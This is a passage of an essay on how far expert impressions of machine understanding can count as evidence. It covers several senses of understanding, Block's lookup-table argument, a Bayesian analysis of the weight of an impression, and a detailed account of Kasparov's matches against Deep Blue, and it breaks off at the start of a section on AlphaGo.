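# How much expert impressions of machine understanding are worth as evidence

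## Expert impressions, understanding and evidence

An expert impression is a skilled person's judgement about what goes on inside a machine, based only on the machine's outputs. Experts have formed such impressions at many of artificial intelligence's public milestones. Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, sensed a new kind of intelligence in IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1996. Twenty years later, Go professionals saw creativity in the moves of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can infer, for example, that a colleague praised only for punctuality probably has few other merits. The field "remains deeply divided" on whether that amounts to understanding, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

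A grandmaster who is convinced that a chess program understands the game knows far more about chess than almost anyone, but may know little about how the program works. How much an expert's conviction should influence an outsider depends on what the expert could observe, what the expert means by "understands", and how often experts would form the same conviction if the machine understood nothing.

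### What each kind of expert can see

A chess master playing a machine sees its moves and the time each one took, and a physician who consults a language model sees its answers. Their skill makes them excellent judges of whether a move or an answer is good, but it does not show them the alternatives the machine rejected, the games or texts used to build it, or what it would have produced on another try. That last gap in their knowledge is large for language models, which compute a range of possible continuations and then pick one. One brilliant reply is a sample of what a model can produce, and Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, distinguishes the samples a user happens to see from what the model has learned.

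The builder, who wrote the program or ran the training, knows things that no opponent can know, such as which openings a team typed in by hand, which texts the model trained on, and which bug was present during a game. When people wrote the rules, the builder can trace an output back to the line of code that caused it, but can't trace a trained network's output as directly. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, point out that engineers know the hardware, the sequence of matrix multiplications and the training objective, but still fail to predict many of the resulting abilities.

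A machine-learning researcher can ask a model the same question a thousand times, reword it, and compare models of different sizes. With access to the network's internal numbers, which companies often withhold, the researcher can also read and alter them. But a researcher who is shaken by an evening's chat with a new model has only a user's evidence for that judgement. Technical training also does not rule out loose thinking about the machine. Lin uses the term "folk theory" for informal pictures such as "just autocomplete" or "proto-agent", and notes that the same researcher can hold them alongside the technical account.

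Philosophers and linguists are experts on what claims imply. A linguist can construct a sentence that a shallow method would get wrong, and a philosopher can show that two people arguing about understanding mean different things by the word. But neither skill shows what a given machine is doing. If a philosopher argues that no program could ever understand, readers can check the premises themselves, and the philosopher's confidence adds little further evidence.

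Many people hold two or three of these roles. The one that counts is the one they occupied when the conviction formed.

### Four senses of understanding

Addition on a pocket calculator is a simple enough example to separate four things people mean by "understanding". Suppose someone enters 4,787 + 2,645 and the display shows 7,432.

Competence means producing correct or strong outputs across a stated range of cases, whatever the cause. A calculator, for example, is competent with any pair of numbers that fits its display. A claim of competence has to include the range because success on one set of tasks may not carry over to another. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) uses school exams as an example, arguing that a good exam has to distinguish understanding from the fragile success that rote learning brings, so it always partly tests whether the ability will transfer to new tasks.

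A machine has structural understanding when its internal states represent the subject matter and it uses them to produce its output. Many calculators hold each digit in its own small group of circuits, add the columns from the right, and store a one whenever a column passes nine. The circuits' states represent digits and carries, and the answer depends on them. In this thin sense the calculator understands addition, but not prices or quantities of anything. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) uses a stricter definition that requires an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities in its target, has stable links to that target, and supports reliable prediction.

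Human-like understanding means reaching the output by the kind of reasons or steps a person would use. The calculator partly meets this standard, because it adds columns and carries, the method schools teach. But a pupil who understands the method can also explain why the one moves left (ten units make one ten) and would notice that 47,432 is far too large. Nothing in the circuit corresponds to either ability.

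A system has conscious understanding if there is something it is like for it to grasp the matter. Hardly anyone thinks a calculator has that. The philosopher John Searle went further in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), arguing that adding machines, like cars, understand nothing at all. He explained the habit of saying that an adding machine "knows how" to add as a metaphor, in which people extend their own purposes to their tools. His argument was based on meaning rather than experience, since the symbols mean something only to the person who presses the keys. On that view, a calculator's correct answers and stored carries don't amount to even a lesser grade of understanding.

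Judging machines by competence can produce the opposite ranking from judging them by internal structure. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) describes two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP stores a finite list of measurements and scores 83% on a test. EQUATION multiplies half the gravitational acceleration by the square of the time, ignores air resistance, and scores 76%. Someone who equates understanding with the score will prefer LOOK-UP, while someone who treats the score only as evidence of what is inside the system will prefer EQUATION, because it contains the relation between time and distance. LOOK-UP fails when given a time missing from its list, but EQUATION still answers, so a test on new cases can reveal a difference that the original test missed. An expert who says that a machine understands, without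 saying in which sense, has not made a claim that either test could confirm or refute.

### Block's lookup-table machine

A calculator could also work by lookup. To add any two whole numbers below 100, it would need a table of 10,000 entries, and its answers would exactly match those of an adding circuit. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) observes that children do something similar when they memorize their multiplication tables.

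The philosopher Ned Block took this idea to its limit in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He was arguing against the view that sensible conversation is all there is to intelligence. That view grew out of Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Block imagines a list of every string of sentences that someone could type in an hour, which is finite because English has finitely many words. A huge team records only the strings in which one party replies sensibly throughout, perhaps by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. The judge then types C, and the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B, C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. The machine can reply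 sensibly in this way for the whole hour, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because people thought of every reply in advance.

Another of Block's examples is closer to the case of the chess masters. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, with Black against one and White against the other, and relays each one's moves to the other. Both may form a high opinion of Jones, because they correctly see that the moves are of grandmaster strength but don't know that the other grandmaster chose them.

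Nobody could build the table. Block calculated that, with about 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and a hundred sentences in an hour of conversation, there would be 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, allowed longer messages and about fifty exchanges and arrived at 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ entries. Even the messages a judge could type in a single turn, roughly 10³⁶⁷, outnumber the cubic Planck lengths (a unit of volume far smaller than any particle) in the observable universe, of which there are about 10¹⁸⁵. Shieber (2014), in *There can be no Turing-Test–passing memorizing machines*, asked how long a test such a machine could pass if it had to obey the laws of physics. Shieber summarised the answer in *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) as a few seconds at most.

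Block replied that he was attacking a definition, which fails if a counterexample is even logically possible. That seems right, but it doesn't affect the argument from size, which is that a real machine that behaves well over a wide range can't be a lookup table, even if no amount of good behaviour logically guarantees a particular mechanism. Some critics of Searle went further. According to *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), they held that a program compact enough to exist could pass the test only if it had representations of abstract concepts and some capacity to learn and reason, because nothing else would explain how it fits into so little space. The essay calls this reply extremely interesting but takes no position on it.

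A machine that impresses an expert need not contain anything like those representations, because other possibilities lie between the giant table and a mind: short programs that exploit their audience, stored fragments, sheer calculation, and borrowed work like Jones's. Block describes ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s, which looked for key words such as "father" and turned the user's sentences back into questions. It took about two hundred lines of code, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. ELIZA rarely fooled people for long if they set out to explore its limits, so a brief or friendly encounter is much weaker evidence than a long and suspicious one. Block adds that judges can also make the opposite mistake and reject an intelligent machine because its style seems mechanical to them.

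### What one impression does to the odds

Bayes' rule turns these possibilities of error into arithmetic. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Write U for "the machine understands", in one stated sense, and I for "the expert comes away convinced that it does". Then:

P(U given I) / P(not-U given I) = P(U) / P(not-U) × P(I given U) / P(I given not-U)

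The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

The figures in this example are invented. Before hearing from the expert, an outsider gives a 10% probability that a machine understands, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose the expert becomes convinced 90% of the time when a machine understands and 60% of the time when it does not. The ratio of these rates is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so the expert's conviction raises the odds to 1.5 to 9, a probability of about 14%. Counting machines gives the same result. Of 1,000 machines, 100 understand, and 90 of those convince the expert. The other 900 do not understand, but 540 of them also convince the expert. Of the 630 machines that convince the expert, 90 understand, or one in seven.

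Nearly all the leverage lies in the 60%. If the expert never missed a machine that understood, so that the 90% became 100%, the probability would rise only from 14% to about 16%. Lowering the rate of false impressions does far more:

| Conviction arises when understanding is present | Conviction arises when it is absent | Likelihood ratio | Probability after the impression (10% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
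| 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 14% |
| 90% | 30% | 3 | 25% |
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 50% |
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 91% |

The table does not include how strongly the expert feels, which can matter only by changing the two rates. Suppose the expert reports overwhelming certainty, a rarer state that occurs with 30% of the machines that understand and 20% of those that do not. The ratio is still 1.5. Certainty is stronger evidence only if its ratio is higher than 1.5, and someone would have to check this.

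With the same figures, an easily impressed expert's failure to be impressed is stronger evidence than their being impressed. The likelihood ratio is 0.1 / 0.4, or one quarter, which lowers the probability that the machine understands from 10% to under 3%.

The weight of an expert's impression depends on how often experts credit machines with understanding when the machines have it, compared with how often they do so when the machines lack it. These two rates must be estimated separately for each sense of understanding. For competence, the ratio of the first to the second is high, because a grandmaster who loses to an engine and calls it strong is very unlikely to be wrong. For structural understanding, the ratio depends on how often a machine without the relevant internal states produces the same moves or sentences. For conscious understanding, the first rate has not been measured, because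 nobody can point to a machine known to have such understanding. Measuring the second rate requires machines that impress people and whose workings somebody knows. Agreement among several experts is also hard to weigh, since one shared cause may have convinced them all.

### How the machines produce their outputs

A classical chess engine chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. An average position offers about 35 legal moves, so two moves by each side already lead to some 1.5 million sequences. The engine plays out a great many of them, skips those that cannot affect its choice, and scores each final position with a formula that counts pieces and weighs features such as king safety. It then works backwards, assuming the opponent will always pick the reply that is worst for the engine, and plays the move with the best guaranteed score. Many current engines have replaced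 the hand-written formula with a small neural network. Looking inside a classical engine mostly means reading a log, where the builder can print the predicted line of play and the scores that led the engine to choose one move over another.

A game-playing neural network, which stores no such formula, takes the board as a grid of numbers and passes them through many layers, each of which multiplies and combines the numbers from the layer before. Training adjusts the multipliers, often millions of them, until the outputs fit the moves of strong players or the results of games that the program plays against itself. Programs such as AlphaGo combine search with a policy network and a value network. The policy network assigns a probability to each possible next move, which narrows down the moves to examine, and the value network estimates who will win from a position, which helps to judge where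 those moves lead. Nobody writes down what makes a shape on the Go board good, and the networks contain only the multipliers and the numbers computed with them, with no record of reasons for a move. *Is the “Theory-theory” of Understanding a Mistake?* contrasts older artificial intelligence, which used explicit rules, with systems of this sort, which succeed through a vast store of context-sensitive dispositions acquired from experience.

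A language model is a neural network that engineers train to predict text, and usually train further to answer questions and act. It splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("unhappiness" may become "un", "h" and "appiness"), and turns each token into a list of numbers. Successive layers then add information from the earlier text to these numbers. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the numbers for "bat" may start with traces of both the animal and the sport, and lose the animal if "baseball" came before. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. A separate rule picks one, the system adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Lin stresses that training produces an approximation to how language continues in context, not a table of canned replies. Further training on instructions and human ratings changes the same internal numbers as the initial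 training. A finished product may also add search tools, stored notes and filters, so an expert who talks to a chatbot is judging the whole system, not only the model.

Interpretability research examines a network's internal states to find out how it produces its outputs. One of its tools is the probe, a small model trained to read a given piece of information from those states. Keller and Eisenmann describe a team that ran true and false statements through Llama-3-8B, a small language model from Meta, recorded the activity in its layers, and trained a probe to distinguish the two groups. The probe classified clear-cut statements correctly 94% of the time using processed activity from the twelfth layer. So the network's states contain information about truth, but a probe can't show whether the network uses it.

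Researchers can test whether a system uses an internal state by changing that state and observing whether the output changes as predicted. If a calculator adds column by column, switching off the one carried from the units to the tens should make 4,787 + 2,645 come out as 7,422. A calculator that worked from a stored table would have no carry to switch off. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a case from Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of 2024. Researchers found a pattern of activity that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they held the pattern at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge. This is evidence that the model uses that state, and so of structural understanding on a very small scale, but it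 does not generalise to the whole model. Beckmann and Queloz stress that memorised fragments and shallow shortcuts coexist with more sophisticated mechanisms in a single network, so the useful question is which of them handles the task at hand. Keller and Eisenmann add that existing methods explain only a narrow subset of abilities, prompts or neurons.

### The order of the steps

Assessing an expert's statement that a machine does or does not understand starts with identifying which system, which range of tasks and which of the four senses of understanding the statement refers to. The next step is to find which move or reply gave the expert that impression, and what caused the machine to produce it. Kasparov's games against Deep Blue allow an unusually full answer. The third step is to ask whether the expert could have learned to judge machines, which requires having made such judgements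 before and found out which were wrong. The impression can then be considered alongside what engineers and interpretability researchers know about how the machine works. Where they know a good deal, the impression may add little. The likelihood ratio is estimated last because each of the earlier answers affects it.

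## Trace the impression to its cause: Kasparov and Deep Blue

Garry Kasparov played two six-game matches against Deep Blue. He won the first, in Philadelphia in February 1996, and lost the rematch in New York in May 1997. After each match he wrote about what he felt at the board, and IBM's engineers later published an account of how the machine worked, along with logs of its calculations. Few expert impressions of a machine are so well documented. For four moments in these matches, a reader can compare what Kasparov saw, what he inferred, and what the machine was computing.

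### The pawn sacrifice of 1996

In the first game in Philadelphia, which Kasparov lost, Deep Blue pushed a pawn to a square where he could easily take it. Writing in Time magazine, he called this "a wonderful and extremely human move" and said he might have offered the same pawn if he had been playing White. The move broke up his pawns and opened the board around his king. He could find no forced way for White to win the pawn back, so a human player would have had to trust instinct that the damage was worth a pawn. He believed that computers judged positions mainly by counting material and could not tell whether a change in the pawn structure would matter later. He sensed "a new kind of intelligence across the table".

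Kasparov later found out that Deep Blue had calculated the line up to the point where it regained the pawn, six moves on, so by its calculation the move was not a sacrifice. The score of the game in *Deep Blue vs Kasparov* shows White offering the pawn on move 23 and capturing one on move 26. The capture came six half-moves after the offer (a half-move is one turn by one side), so Kasparov was probably counting half-moves. Feng-hsiung Hsu and Murray Campbell, two of the builders, told the eyewitness who wrote *Kasparov vs. DEEP BLUE* that in the middle of the game the 1996 machine relied on a fairly straightforward search with several enhancements.

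Kasparov was right that the move was strong and had the effects he described. He was wrong only about what had produced it, because he saw competence and inferred human-like understanding. He raised the philosophical problem himself when he asked whether a machine that makes the move he would make, but for completely different reasons, has made an intelligent move.

The discovery reassured him, and he used it against the machine. He changed the order of moves in a well-known opening so that the position no longer matched the machine's database, and he avoided giving it anything concrete to calculate towards. He won three of the other five games and drew two, which is good evidence that he had understood something about how the machine worked.

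But Kasparov believed that computers calculate as far as they can and then add up a score, and that they therefore don't play certain kinds of move. The pawn sacrifice had undermined only the second belief. A calculating machine can play any move if the benefit appears within its search or if its scoring formula rewards it. A list of moves that computers never make holds only for a given search depth and formula, and IBM had fifteen months to change both.

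### How the 1997 machine chose its moves

According to *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), the IBM team judged the search to be good enough and spent that time mostly on the evaluation function, the formula that scores a position. The function was built into special chess chips, which could now recognise about 8,000 patterns, up from around 6,400. A position's score is essentially the sum of the values assigned to its patterns, which range from a certain piece standing on a certain square to complicated features of king safety and pawn structure. The engineers added several patterns to address specific weaknesses they had noticed in the 1996 games against Kasparov and in practice games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, whom IBM had hired to work on the program.

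For example, rooks are strong on columns without pawns in the way, so the formula gave them points for standing there. It also gave a rook about half of those points if the pawn blocking its column could capture an enemy pawn, because the column might soon open. Campbell and colleagues call this feature critically important in game 2 of the rematch, though they don't say at which move. By move 36 of that game, White's two rooks stood one behind the other on the edge of the board, behind a pawn that could capture. A grandmaster would describe such a position as pressure that White can release at the right moment, and the formula added points for it.

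The search ran on 480 of these chips and averaged 126 million positions per second in its longer calculations. In three minutes it could examine every line to a depth of about twelve half-moves, and it searched forcing lines further. When a player had only one or very few good replies, the program gave that line some credit, and it looked deeper once the credit passed 2. A credit of 2.5 added one half-move to the search and a credit of 3.25 added two. The program tracked each player's credit separately because forced replies on both sides would otherwise have made the search grow without end.

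Campbell and colleagues give search depths for the position before White's 37th move in game 2, measured on Deep Blue Jr., a smaller version that ran on one of the system's thirty computers. In the twelfth round of the search, the software part looked between 8 and 23 half-moves ahead. The chips continued from there, and the engineers estimated that the longest lines reached 29 to 39 half-moves. Most lines were far shorter, so the machine could search one sequence of moves very deeply and miss something closer in another.

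### The random move in the first game of the rematch

Kasparov won the first game in New York. Near the end, in an already lost position, Deep Blue, playing Black, moved a rook to the square d1 on move 44 (written 44...Rd1). The move was so bad that IBM's team resigned after Kasparov's reply.

Campbell told Foo, in the radio report *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, that the program had been working on a move that would have prolonged the game, but at the last second a bug made it play a random one. He had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night looking for the logic behind the move. His theory is that Kasparov took it as a sign of something deep, began to overestimate the machine, and so did not look for a draw in the next game. Campbell added that he did not know whether this was true.

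Mig Greengard, Kasparov's longtime aide, told Foo that he had asked Kasparov about it, and that Kasparov had called the theory ridiculous and said the move had no effect on him or his later play.

Campbell is an authority on the bug but not on what Kasparov was thinking. Kasparov is the only witness to that, though he was speaking through an aide, many years later, about a painful defeat. Two other accounts fit the denial better. Michael Khodarkovsky, who belonged to Kasparov's camp, writes with Shamkovich in *A new era* that the machine played game 1 the way they were used to seeing computers play, materialistic and tactical. Schaeffer and Plaat, computer scientists who followed the match, recall in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (1997) that Kasparov was exuberant after a game in which the machine had done exactly what he expected. If 44...Rd1 had shaken him, one would expect some trace of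 it in their account.

Whatever its effect on Kasparov, the move came from a fault in the code and had no purpose. Strong players are trained to look for the purpose behind an opponent's move, and with enough ingenuity they can find one even where none exists. Only somebody with access to the program or its logs could have told them that the move was a mistake in the code.

### Moves 36 and 37 of the second game

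Kasparov based his preparation for the rematch on what he called the conventional wisdom about playing computers, which was to play slowly, avoid early clashes and wait for positional mistakes. In game 2 he chose a closed, passive position with Black, and according to Greengard he also set the kind of trap computers usually fell for.

The bait was pawns, which Deep Blue could have collected by sending its queen to b6, deep in Black's position, on its 36th move. *Deep Blue's cheating move* (Silver, 2015) reprints grandmaster John Nunn's notes from the time. In Nunn's main line after 36.Qb6, White wins two pawns, but Black advances a central pawn to e4 and gets active play for the queen and bishop. According to a chess column in The Independent, grandmasters in the audience predicted 36.Qb6 and the moves that follow. Deep Blue instead exchanged a pair of pawns with 36.axb5 and then played 37.Be4,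 which put a bishop on the square Black's pawn needed. This left Black with no active plan, and Kasparov resigned eight moves later.

Nunn found the choice remarkable because most programs, including the commercial programs Fritz and Hiarcs, took the pawns immediately. The grandmaster Yasser Seirawan, who commented on the match, later called it an incredibly refined move. So Kasparov was not alone in thinking the moves were unlike a computer's.

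He drew two different conclusions from them. After game 3 he told the audience that the play had stunned him and suggested that people might have been making moves for the machine. Schaeffer and Plaat report that he repeatedly said he "knew" how computers played. He thought they could not find a move like 37.Be4, which only the best players in the world would see, and then overlook an easy draw at the end of the same game. Later in May he credited the machine, writing in *IBM OWES MANKIND A REMATCH* that it had shown "a very human sense of danger" by declining a short-term advantage, and that this might mark a revolution in computer science worthy of a Nobel Prize.

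The program's time rules, as its builders describe them, help explain the "sense of danger". Deep Blue searched in rounds, each deeper than the last, and normally stopped after its share of the remaining time, about three minutes. If the score of its preferred move had fallen by 15 points or more on its internal scale since the previous round, or seemed about to, it kept searching until it found an acceptable alternative, finished the round, or used about a third of the time left on the clock. Campbell and colleagues say that this rule often took effect during games, but that the search reached the final time limit only once in the match.

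According to Schaeffer and Plaat, Deep Blue's first choice in game 2 was to move its queen to b6, because this won material. They say the move's score fell deeper in the search because Black got a good deal of activity in return. The program kept searching for about 15 minutes and found a way to hold on to the gains without allowing that activity, all within its search depth. To an opponent, a long pause followed by an unexpectedly subtle move could look like a player having second thoughts, or like the machine's operators consulting a grandmaster.

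### Which move took so long

The accounts disagree about which move Deep Blue spent 15 minutes on. Schaeffer and Plaat say it was 37.Be4. Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich say it was move 35, when White's bishop captured a knight, and that the delay was one of the things that made Kasparov's team suspicious. Both accounts are essentially recollections from before the machine's records became public.

In *Game 2, IBM Kasparov vs. Deep Blue, move 36.axb5*, Mader (2006) consulted the logs IBM had by then put on its website. If Mader read them correctly, Deep Blue spent almost seven minutes on move 36.

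The hard decision also came at move 36. Once White has played 36.axb5 and Black has recaptured, engines find 37.Be4 fairly easily. A player quoted in the forum discussion *Deep Blue blunder* reports that it was the immediate first choice of the engines Rybka and Fritz, though Fritz 9 later switched to the queen move. At move 36 the same engines chose 36.Qb6 however long they ran. The rejection of the queen move that Schaeffer and Plaat describe therefore most likely happened at move 36, and took about seven minutes rather than fifteen. Mader gives no times for the moves just before and after, so there may have been a second long pause.

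The correction matters for the suspicion itself. Kasparov's public complaint was about 37.Be4, but the stranger decision had come a move earlier.

### What later engines chose

At 130 million positions per second, Deep Blue could have examined about 55 billion positions in seven minutes. Mader, who was not writing to defend IBM, let two commercial engines do at least that much work on an ordinary computer, and neither chose 36.axb5. He found this odd, because their formulas and search methods should have been better than those of 1997.

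Nine years later, Silver gave the position to newer engines. Houdini 4, Stockfish 6 and Komodo 8 all picked Deep Blue's move, and Komodo did so after examining roughly an eightieth as many positions.

| Engine | Reported by | Time spent on move 36 | Positions examined | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue (1997) | Mader, from the logs | almost 7 minutes | about 55 billion (estimate) | 36.axb5 |
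| Fritz 9 | Mader | 21 hours | 75 billion | 36.Qb6 |
| Deep Shredder 9 | Mader | 47 hours | 66 billion | 36.Qb6 |
| Komodo 8 | Silver | just over 2 minutes | 0.7 billion | 36.axb5 |

The two engines that disagreed with Deep Blue, Fritz and Deep Shredder, also scored the tempting move, 36.Qb6, lower as they searched deeper. Fritz at first valued it at an advantage of two pawns, but five rounds deeper the value was down to about one pawn, and it stayed there. Deep Shredder's estimate fell from 1.39 pawns to 0.52 over two days of analysis. Schaeffer and Plaat describe the same kind of drop in Deep Blue, but Fritz and Shredder never found an alternative that they scored higher. Slightly different values for open columns or active bishops could be enough to change which move scores higher, and the Deep Blue team had spent a year adjusting such values.

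Silver also shows that the choice mattered less than people thought. The queen move is strong too, if White follows it with the bishop move to e4 instead of grabbing pawns. Deep Blue had more than one good option, so we don't need to credit it with rare insight to explain its choice.

A program on sale before the match could find 37.Be4. In *Deep Blue - Kasparov, 1997 game 2*, a forum discussion by Corbit and others, one member reported in 2021 that Rebel 8.0, a program for home computers released in 1996, found the move after running for an hour in an emulator. The member had not worked out how long this would have taken on the hardware of the time, and an old version of Fritz failed the same test. Kasparov had written in May 1997 that no other program in the world could correctly evaluate the consequences of the position, but Rebel at least arrived at the move. Another member posted an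 analysis by Stockfish 14.1 that puts White 2.28 pawns ahead after 37.Be4 and only 0.64 ahead after the queen move.

### The resignation

Kasparov resigned game 2 after Deep Blue's 45th move, Ra6. His friends and many others soon concluded that he could have given up his bishop, moved his queen to e3, and drawn by checking White's king over and over (perpetual check). His team waited to tell him until lunch the next day, after he had drunk a glass of wine. Schaeffer and Plaat write that he thought for five minutes and then conceded that he had missed the draw.

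Kasparov explained that he had trusted the machine's calculations and assumed it would not overlook such a thing. Greengard likewise says that a player in a bad position against a person tries the long shot, because the opponent may have miscalculated, but that Kasparov gave the computer the benefit of the doubt.

That trust was also an expert impression, and he acted on it at once. He knew that Deep Blue calculated extremely well and acted as if it never missed anything. But it could search only a limited number of moves ahead. In Schaeffer and Plaat's account, the better bishop move was within the machine's search depth and the perpetual check was just beyond it. Repeated checks are hard for any search because the attacker can keep checking for many moves before it becomes clear that the king can't escape.

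Engine users have argued ever since about whether the position was drawn. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* calls it only "possibly drawn". In the discussion with Corbit, one programmer recalled that at least two engines had scored the queen move as level after running for about a day. Another programmer, Uri Blass, replied that they had done so only because the material was equal, and offered to play White's side by correspondence. *Deep Blue blunder*, a discussion from 2008, accepts the draw but finds that Deep Blue could have avoided it by checking with the queen (45.Qd7+). This would have kept an advantage that the engine Rybka put at 2.84 pawns after almost nine hours. If Blass is right, Kasparov resigned a bad position rather than a drawn one. Either way, he gave up without trying the one defence that might have worked because of what he believed about his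 opponent.

Greengard asked how something could "play like God, then play like an idiot" in one game. During the match, Kasparov treated this unevenness as a sign of human help, but it is weak evidence for that. A grandmaster stepping in for a single move would have made the play uneven, but so would the limits of the program's search, without any human help. Schaeffer and Plaat add that Kasparov had missed the "easy" draw himself, so a human helper might well have missed it too.

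### The premise that failed

Kasparov reasoned the same way in both years. He assumed that no machine played moves of a certain kind, so when Deep Blue played one, he concluded that either a new kind of intelligence or a person was behind it.

Nobody could dispute the second step, since the move was on the board and few people were better qualified than Kasparov to say what kind of move it was. The weak point was the first step, a claim about computers. Kasparov's evidence for it came from the programs he had played and from the 1996 version of Deep Blue. The forum contributor who tested Rebel suspects that Kasparov's idea of computer chess came largely from Fritz, a program with a reputation for grabbing pawns. Schaeffer and Plaat similarly criticize his preparation, saying he refused to believe that Deep Blue could be much better than commercial programs. He could truthfully have said only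 that no program he knew played such moves, which was little evidence about a new machine with a redesigned evaluation function, which IBM had kept secret.

Kasparov had steered game 2 towards a blocked position because computers were supposed to handle those badly. The chess column in The Independent disputed this at the time, objecting that computers are weak in blocked positions only when nothing is happening. In this game Deep Blue, as White, had play on one side of the board, and the blocked centre made it easier for the machine to concentrate its calculation there.

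Kasparov's own 1996 essay also gave him reason to distrust such impressions. He described his reaction to the pawn sacrifice with the words "A computer, I thought, would never make such a move", then reported that the computer had made it by ordinary calculation. He seems to have taken the episode as proof that computers only calculate, but it also proved that he could not tell from a single move what calculation could produce.

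The premise misled Kasparov again in the last game of the rematch. On his seventh move he played a pawn to h6, which allowed White a well-known and very strong knight sacrifice. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, he later explained that he expected the knight to retreat because machines don't give up a piece for a pawn without a concrete gain. Schaeffer and Plaat think it more likely that he played two moves in the wrong order. Deep Blue sacrificed the knight immediately, and Kasparov concluded that the move must have been in its opening book, the stored collection of moves for the start of the game. Campbell and colleagues describe the book as about 4,000 positions that grandmasters, mainly Benjamin, had entered by hand. If Kasparov was right about the book, the move did come from human judgement, applied within the rules and before the game, much as human judgement produced the moves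 that Block's imaginary Jones relayed between two grandmasters.

So Kasparov drew opposite conclusions from the same kind of surprise. In 1996 he thought the machine had a new kind of intelligence. In 1997 he suspected that a human was helping it, then returned to his first view in print a few weeks later. The moves could not settle the question, because both explanations predicted moves that looked human. His conclusion depended instead on how the match was going, how far he trusted IBM, and what he had been told about the program. An outsider who had heard only that the world champion found the play inhumanly good, or all too human, would have learned, correctly, that it was excellent and that it did not fit Kasparov's idea of a computer.

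### The grounds for suspicion

Kasparov had reasons for distrust that did not depend on any theory of how computers play. IBM was both his opponent and the match's sponsor, so it paid all the supposedly impartial people involved. IBM's team knew his games thoroughly, while he had almost no information about the new machine. By his account, the team also told him that they could change the program's style and evaluation between games, so game 1 had taught him less than he thought.

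He complained mainly about the printouts of the machine's calculations. A press report reproduced as *Deep Blue Defeats Kasparov in Game 2* describes him asking for them again at the end of the match. By then IBM had agreed only to leave a copy with a third party. Asked whether he was accusing the team of cheating, he said some things in the match were "well beyond my understanding". Chung-Jen Tan, who led the Deep Blue team, said the computer had received no human help during the games. Kasparov then challenged IBM to a ten-game match with an independent organiser and asked for the logs of ten other games in advance. IBM declined and retired the machine. According to Mader, the logs became public about three years later.

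Benjamin defended IBM in a reader's comment under Silver's article. He attributed its behavior to indifference rather than the concealment others suspected. IBM, he wrote, had nothing to gain from another match, wanted the hardware for other work, and thought only a few conspiracy theorists cared about the logs. He had received copies in 1997. Other readers replied that IBM could have edited the logs before publishing them, and that only a demonstration on the original machine would have settled the matter.

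Even a demonstration might have been less decisive than they assumed. Campbell and colleagues note that the search was not deterministic. Hundreds of chips worked in parallel, and small differences in timing affected which processor did what, so the machine could conceivably have played a different move from the same position. A fair test would have needed many repetitions, with the program in the exact state it was in on 4 May 1997.

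IBM's secrecy is poor evidence of cheating, because a company protecting its publicity and trade secrets would have behaved much the same way. But it deprived Kasparov of an explanation of the machine's play, the one thing that could have corrected his impression quickly. In 1996 he had learned how the machine came to its sacrifice, and he won the match. After game 2 in 1997, he had to play four more games without knowing what he was facing, and he wrote afterwards that game 2 had stopped him from concentrating as he normally could.

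Kasparov changed his mind in his book *Deep Thinking* (2017). *Kasparov Thinks Deeply about His Battle with a Machine* (Schaeffer, 2017), a review of the book, quotes him as saying that he used to answer "I don't know" when people asked whether Deep Blue had cheated, but that after twenty years his answer was "no". He remained angry that there had been no rematch. In a passage quoted in the discussion with Corbit, he admits that he was wrong about what had upset him most and owes the team an apology. He writes that the moves of game 2 were unique only for their time, and that within five years commercial engines on standard servers could reproduce all of Deep Blue's best ones. That slightly overstates the engines' ability, since Fritz 9 and Deep Shredder 9 were still choosing 36.Qb6 in 2006.

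## Separate surprise from insight: the reactions to AlphaGo

In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players of the previous decade, by four games to one in Seoul. Two moves became famous, AlphaGo's move 37 in game 2 and Lee's move 78 in game 4. Both startled the experts who were watching and soon gained a reputation as strokes of genius. Analysis with stronger programs has since supported the first move and found a flaw in the second, so the pair is a good test of how much experts' surprise is worth as evidence.

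### Why move 37 looked wrong

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. The stones stay there unless the opponent captures them by filling every empty point next to their group. Broadly, whoever surrounds more of the board wins. Players number the lines from the edge inwards. In *Innovations of AlphaGo*, Baker and Fan (2017) quote a saying that the fourth line brings influence, the third brings territory, and the second brings only defeat. Territory is points a player can already count. Influence is the effect stones have on the area around them, which may turn into points later.

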